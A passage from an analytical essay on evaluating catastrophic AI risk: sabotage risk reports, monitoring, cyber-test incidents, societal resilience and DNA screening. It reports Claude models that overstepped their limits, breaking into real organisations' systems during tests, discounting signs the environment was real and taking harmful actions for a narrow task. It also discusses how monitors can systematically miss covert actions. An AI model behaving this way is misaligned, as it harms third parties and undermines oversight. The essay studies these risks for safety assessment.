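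But the factors are not independent. Most of Anthropic's case depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and that in that case pervasive misalignment would be ten times as likely and wholly unmitigated. That row's risk would then be 10 instead of 0.5, and the average over both possibilities would be 0.975, nearly twice the original figure. Mowshowitz objects to the "somewhat likely" rating for mitigation on related grounds. If pervasive misalignment existed and nobody knew, the company would already be badly wrong about its model and would have a poor chance of limiting the harm.

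He is also unconvinced that context-dependent misalignment is less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. The context could be one where the model has a lot to gain or is confident that nobody is testing it.

### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic argues that a model would have to attempt most kinds of harm repeatedly, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If the monitors catch each attempt independently with probability *d*, the chance that they miss all *n* is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Even a monitor that catches only 5% of attempts would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one of fifty attempts.

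The calculation fails if the misses follow a pattern. A monitor that never catches a particular kind of action will miss it even if it happens fifty times. Mowshowitz raises this concern about the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two tests also discarded most of the genuine cases. If it discards genuine cases at random, the rest may still reveal a problem.

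The company has a practical reason to filter so heavily, since its staff review around 50 cases a week by hand. Without the filter, they would face roughly 9,000 a week if nearly all the alarms are false. The share of harm that goes unmitigated therefore depends partly on how many people the company assigns to review alarms, a number that no test of the model can measure.

### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

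*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic gave nearly the same rating in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

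The immediate reason for the higher rating was a series of incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said the rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after the incidents were disclosed. It had written in August that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it had chosen the more cautious one.

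Mowshowitz strongly disagrees that "very low" was still defensible. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly training a model to misbehave, as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but admits nobody seems to have strictly defined these words. An assessor therefore cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

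The vagueness reflects the state of the evidence. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the company avoided the term "safety case" because in other fields it suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. AI companies have neither, and although they can count incidents, there were hardly any until recently.

### Conditions that can change without the model

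Anthropic's case in February also depended on conditions outside the model. Staff could see much of what the model did in their ordinary work, and no major government relied heavily on it. Either condition could change while the model stayed the same, for example if staff stopped reading the code it wrote or a ministry started using it to draft most decisions.

The second condition is hard for a developer to check. Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, but it knew less about their use than about its own, because it can monitor its staff far more closely than its customers. In August it judged catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use, but the evidence for that comparison is uneven.

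Anthropic now also reviews a new model before its staff use it widely. It first allowed only limited use of Model 2, in parts of the company with better controls. The review of Model 2 was short and, as Mowshowitz points out, such reviews have to rely mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions. Some of the most useful evidence about how a model behaves inside an organisation emerges only after the organisation starts using it.

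### METR's reviews of the research threat

Anthropic separately assesses the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of AI or other technologies beyond what people can manage. In February it rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6, based mainly on its survey of 16 staff. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion.

The survey was small, its response options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could fully replace researchers.

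METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. This evidence was enough to confirm the rating, but most of it became available only after Anthropic had released the model. If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

By August, Anthropic had better measurements. One test measured whether a model could find the underlying cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excluded problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

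Anthropic's early warning threshold is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. To apply it, the company has to estimate how fast its researchers would be working without AI, which a benchmark cannot measure. Anthropic thought it was still below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

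The disagreement matters because Anthropic plans to complete four safety measures by the time a model reaches that point: much stronger security, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and better internal attempts to break its own safeguards. Only the alignment assessments mainly examine the model. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing all four.

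For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. However, reviewers who see only a company's description of its monitoring can check whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the monitoring works.

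### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents behind the higher rating happened during tests of worst-case capability, so the testing itself created a danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

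Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models. It identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

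A human security tester who attacked a real company after a client supplied the wrong address could reasonably blame the client. If the tester had noticed signs of the mistake and carried on, both would be at fault. The number of incidents to expect is similarly a product:

expected incidents = runs × chance that a run can reach real systems × chance of harmful conduct if it can

As an invented example, if the company does 100,000 runs, each with a 1% chance of exposure, and each exposed run has a 0.5% chance of harmful conduct, it should expect five incidents. Halving either chance halves that number.

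In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Allowing for the small sample, the underlying rate was probably between 11% and 35%. This is good evidence for the model-centric side, because the conduct recurred when the access was intentional. The institute has nevertheless stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

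The institute's 21% can't be fairly compared with the handful of incidents in Anthropic's much larger set of runs. Many of Anthropic's runs may never have reached a real system, the models and tasks differed, and the institute's figure covers more kinds of conduct than breaking into a computer.

Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents. After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff discovered a set of affected transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further case of similar severity.

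When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low in February, it did not know that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system. The evidence about the model was incomplete because the company had not noticed its own mistake.

American lawmakers have asked about both. In August, the office of Representative Greg Casar (2026) published a letter asking for a detailed account of the incidents, including any negligence. In a follow-up letter, the lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not fully answered their questions about what the models' reasoning showed. They made the same complaint about questions that concerned the company rather than the model's conduct, including whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand and which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

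A company's mistakes can also change the model's tendencies. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. After an error like that, an assessor can no longer treat the company's failure and the model's tendencies as separate causes.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had a similar problem when a research model gained limited internet access, and it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August.

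OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes reduce exposure even if the model's tendencies don't improve. That is sensible when a company can close a network connection in days but doesn't know how long it would take to train out a bad tendency.

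The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. In Anthropic's January case, noticing took about seven months, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference.

### Analysing the whole organisation for hazards

Safety engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control, to find such gaps before an accident. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for control actions that would be unsafe and works out how each could come about.

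In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published scenario in which a company uses controls to contain a possibly hostile AI agent. STPA recognises four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the 2026 hacking tests, they might look like this:

| Problem with the action | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Nobody blocks the connection to the internet |
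| Someone takes it in dangerous conditions | Staff turn off safeguards while real systems are within reach |
| The timing or order is wrong | A run starts before anyone has checked the connection |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A search of old transcripts ends before it has covered every affected run |

For each entry, the analyst asks why a competent person might do this. In the third, the team and the partner might each have believed that the other had checked the connection. Requiring a direct test of the connection before every run would fix this, whatever model was being tested.

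Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods might miss, and recommended using it alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations. He analysed a scenario from a paper, not a working laboratory, so his study does not show that the method reduces accidents at an AI company. Analysing a real company would require an accurate diagram of who controls what, which outsiders rarely have, and the analysis would need updating whenever the company reorganised.

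STPA also produces no probabilities. A manager can't tell from a long list of hazards which to fix first or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To make those judgments, the company still needs something like Anthropic's breakdown. The breakdown's estimate of the unmitigated share would be more credible, though, if someone had first worked out systematically how each control could fail.

The quality of oversight matters a great deal as long as models cannot reliably evade it, and Anthropic's own case for current models rests on the claim that they cannot. A supporter of model-centric assessment could reply that a sufficiently capable adversarial model would defeat any controls people designed, and this may eventually be true. The unmitigated share would then be close to 1 whatever the organisation did, and the model's tendencies would decide the outcome.

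### Losing control without a hostile model

In both Anthropic's breakdown and most hazard analysis, analysts look for a point where something goes wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such point. David Krueger, who testified in Canada about the limits of safety tests, is a co-author.

They start by observing that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can withhold their labour or cooperation, and this gives force to formal powers such as voting. If AI does more of the work, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them.

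Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose most of their influence through changes that reinforce one another. Each step could be reasonable on its own. For example, a company replaces an analyst because the model is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. A government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies and gives their interests more weight. The companies then use their wealth to shape regulation and culture, which makes further replacement easier. Every model involved might have done what its operator asked, so even a perfect test for misalignment would not detect this loss of influence.

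People could use obedient AI systems to protect their interests, for example by asking for warnings about harmful laws or help organising opposition. Voters could also tax AI companies and distribute the money while they still had the power to do so. But obedient systems give the most help to whoever runs the most computers, so ordinary citizens may not be able to match a government's or a large company's use of them.

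States that live on oil revenue are a rough historical comparison. Political scientists have long argued that such governments can neglect their citizens because they need little tax from them. Yet Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, helped by strong institutions that it had before the oil was discovered. This suggests that disempowerment is not inevitable and that the state of institutions before the change matters. The comparison is imperfect, because oil companies still need human workers, and oil states still need human officials and police.

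The argument is also difficult to use in a decision about one model. It includes no date or threshold, and a single release would usually contribute little to an industry-wide process. In Anthropic's terms, the risk is mostly absolute risk. An assessor could still track how far institutions depend on AI, for instance by asking how often officials reject a model's recommendation and whether a department could continue its work if the model were withdrawn. Developers cannot get this information from their own tests, and governments would have to start collecting it.

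## Measuring how well society could prevent and absorb harm

Dependence on AI is only one of the social conditions that affect how much damage an attack or a failure does. Governments already count hospital beds and track disease outbreaks, and security agencies have some idea how fast companies install patches. Assessors can use such facts only if they connect each one to a step on the path from an AI capability to a catastrophe.

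*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI capability to its wider impact into five stages. A developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails, steals an arms manufacturer's files, and sells them to a hostile state, which copies a weapon.

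Restrictions on models act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the other three and leave the models and their availability as they are. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They sort adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond roughly to the factors in the misuse formula:

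| Kind | Effect | Attack on a power grid | Engineered virus | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Screening DNA orders | *A*, *p* |
| Defence | Makes a harmful use less likely to succeed | Finding and patching flaws | Air filters that prevent the first infections | *p* |
| Remedy | Limits what follows an initial harm | Backup power for hospitals | Early detection and vaccines | *m* |

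The line between initial harm and impact is partly a matter of choice, so an assessor has to fix it before estimating anything.

### Why control over models weakens

Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because they expect control over models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to apply to small companies and perhaps individuals.

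More recent figures support this. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used public data on more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score on six general benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. But the best model in that data set scored only 52%, and developers may have tuned some models to the tests. The result is good evidence that ordinary abilities spread quickly to cheap hardware, but weaker evidence about expert help with virology, because a small model may not have room to store the necessary knowledge.

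In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them. But she doubts that governments can keep the relevant abilities from them for long, because the cost of matching any particular ability falls rapidly, even as the newest models cost more and more to train. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

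She therefore treats the time between an ability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. If matching the ability costs *C* at first, the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, and an attacker can spend *b*, then

buffer in years = log(*C*/*b*) ÷ log(*r*)

In an invented example with a starting cost of $100 million and an attacker who has $100,000, the buffer is three years if costs fall tenfold a year and about six if they fall threefold. The formula assumes that the attacker has to train a model. Someone who can download one only has to wait for a developer to publish it, so the buffer may be far shorter than an estimate based on training costs. Toner wrote that an ability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor now put the gap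 between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

If defenders need longer to prepare than the buffer lasts, society is unprotected for the difference, and both durations can be estimated. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of open models and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She thinks fast progress could still leave too little time. She doesn't extend the argument to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

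### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour adaptation, though they are much more sceptical of claims about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider four ways of governing a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, restricting it as a precaution, making people liable for damage, and building resilience. They think the first two are poorly suited to AI because nobody can establish the risks before people use it. They consider liability somewhat better, but it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, so they emphasise resilience most.

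They object to restricting access mainly because safety then depends on the restriction holding. A leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat it at once, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other protections. Restrictions also concentrate the market, so many products depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, much as worms in the 2000s could spread across the world's Windows computers.

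They divide resilience measures into four groups. The first three, which range from protecting the free press to early warning systems, should help however AI develops. The fourth includes promoting open models and competition, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone worried about loss of control would therefore regard some of these measures as dangerous, so an assessor can't simply count every resilience measure as reducing risk.

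Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They argue for building defences but offer little help with measuring them. A government with a limited budget has to choose between, say, vaccine factories and security staff for water companies. Even if both are worthwhile, it has to decide how much to spend on each and estimate whether either would be ready in time.

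### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a country's readiness. It borrows from disaster research, where analysts often have to judge a community's resilience before any disaster has tested it. The method is to define the qualities that should matter and then choose observable indicators for each. One of the four authors works at the UK AI Security Institute but wrote in a personal capacity.

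The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity means the resources available to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term. Gandhi and colleagues worked out sample indicators for two kinds of threat:

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
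|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; population density; extremist groups; access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; security professionals; how widely people install patches | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; software designed to be secure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term health planning |

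These categories do not match the terms of the misuse formula. The presence of extremist groups affects *A*, the number of attempts, while hospital capacity affects *m*, the share of harm averted, yet both count as vulnerability. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did not respond, which is what *H* means in the formula. They decided this would be too difficult to measure. Their choice makes data easier to find, but an assessor can't use the results to calculate expected harm without a further step.

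They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Some of the results were:

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Larger businesses reporting cyber incidents | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
| Government bodies meeting required cyber practices | 15% | None given |
| Health supply chains, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
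| Controls on risky biological research | 50% | 2nd in the world |

The last row shows why the results were hard to interpret. Australia ranked second in the world with only half marks, and a high rank can just mean that other countries are worse. The same source noted that Australia did not require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA. Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether the country was ready, because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor scores for other countries on the same scale. They did identify areas that were probably weak, including stockpiles, DNA screening, training for chemical and biological emergencies, and the government's own cybersecurity.

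Individual indicators can also mislead. A country may record more cyber incidents because its companies are better at noticing them. The trial used the number of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of security professionals, but many of those developers know little about security. The AI model Claude graded Australia's plan for chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies against a NATO standard, and the table lists its grade of B−.

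Even good indicators may predict outcomes poorly. Much of the Australian biological data came from the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first for preparedness, but the country then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich nations. The index measured plans, laboratories and staff much better than whether leaders would act on advice or the public would follow it.

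A baseline would be more useful if it described what a society has to achieve in a particular emergency. For example, a government could ask whether hospitals could treat everyone who needed oxygen in the third month of an influenza epidemic of a stated severity, rather than whether the country has more hospital beds than average. The assessor could then report how many patients would go untreated, which is much closer to an estimate of harm than a score out of 100.

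### Screening synthetic DNA

Biological defence has fairly distinct parts, which makes it a good test of whether such an assessment is feasible. The first part is keeping dangerous genetic material away from people who might misuse it. Many laboratories order DNA by mail, and suppliers can check the sequence and the customer.

American policy on nucleic acid screening has changed several times, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of research funding. An executive order in mid-2025 overrode that policy, leaving it unclear what would follow. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

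*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new rules for anyone who receives federal money for life sciences. These recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

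The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, more than two years after the 2025 order. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If the buffer lasts only a few months, even this relatively simple defence will arrive well over a year after it ends.

The rules also leave large gaps. Privately funded laboratories and individuals may buy from suppliers that do not screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives further objections from two biosecurity experts who still support screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many short fragments from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA without having it synthesised.

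Congress is considering two bipartisan screening bills, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants it to combine them into a law that covers all suppliers. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. That could extend screening to many countries without a treaty, but suppliers with no American customers would have little reason to adopt the standards.

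Targets would make progress easier to judge. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out some targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. By then, more than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate researchers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

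Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders, and 90% of those catch an order for dangerous material. An attacker who picks one supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the material. If a refusal has no consequences and the attacker tries five suppliers, the chance that at least one fills the order is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28%. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed almost every time. The share of suppliers that screen is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the assessor also knows how quickly the police follow up reports and how well suppliers keep their weaknesses secret.

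Screening might also become less effective as AI improves. Screening software mostly checks for resemblance to known threats, and an AI system might design a sequence that works like a known threat but looks different. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against existing bioterrorism will also work against AI-enabled bioterrorism, which is true of a locked freezer but might not be true of screening software.

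The new policy already directs NIST to run test attacks on screening systems and suppliers. The results could give assessors a measured failure rate for a defence against biological attacks, which they have lacked. But NIST's duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the money is assured.

### Detecting an outbreak and limiting its toll

If prevention fails, the harm depends heavily on how soon someone notices. When an epidemic's cases double every four days, they grow eightfold in 12 days, so a monitoring system that detects it 12 days earlier leaves an eighth as many people to trace and isolate. The number of infections at the time of detection is therefore a better measure of detection than the number of laboratories or monitoring sites.

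Recent American reviews suggest that detection is still weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes US biosecurity governance as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. In August, a Harvard team examined how biological monitoring had failed during COVID-19. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, attribution, response and recovery as connected parts of a defence that could discourage attacks. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) called for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medicines. These are proposals for capacity the country still needs, so an assessor should not count it as already in place.

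Vaccines and treatments reduce harm only once people receive them. During COVID-19, almost a year passed between publication of the virus's genome and the first vaccine approvals in Western countries. Suppose an epidemic would kill people at a steady rate for 500 days, and a vaccine prevents 80% of deaths from the day it arrives. The vaccine would avert about 27% of all deaths if it arrived on day 330, and 64% if it arrived on day 100. The earlier arrival would leave about half as many deaths, so time to delivery is another indicator that an assessor could convert into an estimate of *m*.

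Exercises can show whether institutions would use the tools they have. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND held with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. An observer could record how long participants take to close a border or release a stockpile, and which agency each of them expects to act. But an exercise cannot show how often such a pandemic would occur, and participants may make bolder decisions than they would if real jobs and businesses were at stake.

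Good defences may also reduce the number of attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that another RAND study counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that health services can quickly contain. If so, preparedness lowers *A* as well as raising *m*. Deterrence probably works better on a state with a strategic aim than on someone who simply wants to kill, and the size of the effect is unknown.

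### How far the results could inform a judgement about a model

Anthropic's argument that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build is consistent with this record. The United States took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to an enforceable screening policy, which still covers only part of the market. Measurement is still useful when defences are weak. If a country could avert only a tenth of the deaths from a new virus, *m* is 0.1, and an assessor who knows this will not let a developer rely on vaccines that nobody could deliver in time. The forecasters who expected screening and safeguards to remove most of the added biological risk were considering the two together, so their answers do not support relying on screening alone.

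Another limitation of a score for a whole country is that it is the same for every model. Suppose one model helps people make a virus for which there is a good vaccine, and another helps with a virus for which there is none. If the response would avert 90% of the harm from the first virus and 30% from the second, an attack with the second would do seven times as much damage, given equal likelihood and initial severity. An average score for health security doesn't show this difference. To distinguish between models, the assessor needs a separate estimate of *m* for each threat that a model makes more likely.

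Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust their safeguards to each country's readiness. That might work for attacks on a local power grid. It would work much less well for epidemics, because a person in a well-prepared country could order DNA from a badly regulated one, and the resulting virus could spread to both. For such threats, the least regulated DNA supplier and the slowest health service may matter more than the average level of readiness.

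Developers might also use society's defences as an excuse to weaken their own. If a government spends billions to halve the harm from each successful attack, and a developer then relaxes its filters so that attacks are twice as likely to succeed, expected harm returns to its original level and the public has paid for what the developer saved. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel to their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan count the fact that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies as an advantage. Someone who thinks the companies create the risk could reasonably count it as a drawback.

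In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The direct costs of screening would fall on DNA suppliers, not AI developers. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, and careful suppliers have a commercial reason to want the same rules for less careful competitors. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI developers are avoiding their duties. A better test is whether they keep their own safeguards as strong after the law passes. A government could also charge developers for part of the cost of testing the defences.

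### Who could carry out the assessment

Governments can do most of this work better than developers because they have the necessary legal powers, classified information and money. Many already produce national risk assessments. The OECD studied how 20 countries do so, and Britain publishes a National Risk Register of the most serious threats it faces. Gandhi and colleagues drew on both when they designed their framework.

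A risk register could include versions of existing scenarios in which the attacker has a current AI model. Officials would estimate how well each defence would hold, test the most important ones, and record how long improvements would take. Developers would have to tell governments early what their models can do, since governments cannot easily observe this themselves. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which people identify a risk, choose a response, and check whether it worked. They call a society's ability to keep repeating that cycle "resilience". The repetition matters because a register revised every few years would lag far behind the models.

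Assessing society's protective measures includes assigning responsibility for them. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues) reports on a RAND workshop whose participants set out what each measure depends on, how it might fail and who should carry it out. A record of these details would show, for example, that a plan to distribute vaccines relied on a factory that no agency had agreed to fund.

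Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the American government will build resilience soon. Doing so requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by executive order. They think this is why restrictions appeal to politicians even where resilience would work better.

Governments also have reasons to overstate how well prepared they are, and an accurate register could help attackers by listing the least protected targets. Officials could publish the method and general findings, and give the details only to independent reviewers and the developers that need them. There is not yet a method for loss of control, which Gandhi and colleagues left out of their framework because nobody had defined it well enough to say which social capacities to measure.

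## Deciding on a release with evidence from every layer

A developer with a finished model has to decide within weeks or months whether to release it, so it can't wait for governments to measure every defence. Most evidence about people and society also costs more than a capability test. It therefore makes sense to start with the cheapest evidence that could settle the decision, and to pay for more only while the decision is still open.

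1. Test the model's worst-case capability. Multiply the resulting ceiling on an attack's chance of success by the largest plausible number of attempts. If even that product is clearly below the acceptable risk, stop the inquiry and release the model.
2. Otherwise, estimate who would attack and how much the model would help them.
3. Check how the safeguards perform on live traffic, including traffic from staff and contractors.
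4. Find out how much of this particular harm defenders and institutions could prevent or repair.
5. Decide whether to release, restrict or hold back the model, and set conditions.
6. Record which findings the decision depends on, and reopen it if one of them changes.

The first step will still be enough to decide on a release for many small models, but rarely for the strongest ones. For loss of control, the assessor examines the model's tendencies, access and oversight instead of attackers. CSIS also proposes that evaluators record which physical constraints remain and whether the same capability helps defenders, which covers part of the fourth step.

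### One model through the steps

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model through its own interface, and the threat model is a small group making a known virus. The figures here are invented. Without the model, one group a year makes a serious attempt, with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of added yearly risk.

In the capability test, the model gives expert-level help with the hardest step, so the chance of success could be as high as 1%. Even if the number of attempts stays the same, the model could raise that chance by 0.9 percentage points, so the company has to continue the assessment.

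Trials with people suggest that a group with the model's full help would succeed 0.4% of the time. Forecasters expect the model to encourage more people to try, raising attempts to 1.5 a year. If *f* is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, and the rest do no better than before, then

added risk = 1.5 × (0.1% + 0.3% × *f*) − 0.1%

| Evidence considered | *f* | Added yearly risk, in points |
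|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers, no safeguards | 100% | 0.50 |
| Safeguards as designed | 5% | 0.07 |
| Safeguards as found in operation | 20% | 0.14 |
| The same, with planned DNA screening | 20% | 0.07 |
| Gap in the safeguards closed and retested | 5% | 0.07 |

A check of the live service finds a route that bypasses the filters, which puts the added risk over the limit, although the design documents alone would have justified a release. A new law will make DNA suppliers screen orders, which should stop half of all attacks with or without the model. That would bring the added risk back to 0.07, but the law is not yet in force. Closing the route would have the same effect, so the company closes it and tests it again before releasing the model.

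The formula also gives a condition for reopening the decision. Added risk reaches the limit when *f* is about 11%, so the company should restrict access if later tests suggest that more than one group in nine could get through. It also needs a condition on attempts, because added risk would also reach the limit if the model raised them to a little over 1.7 a year.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

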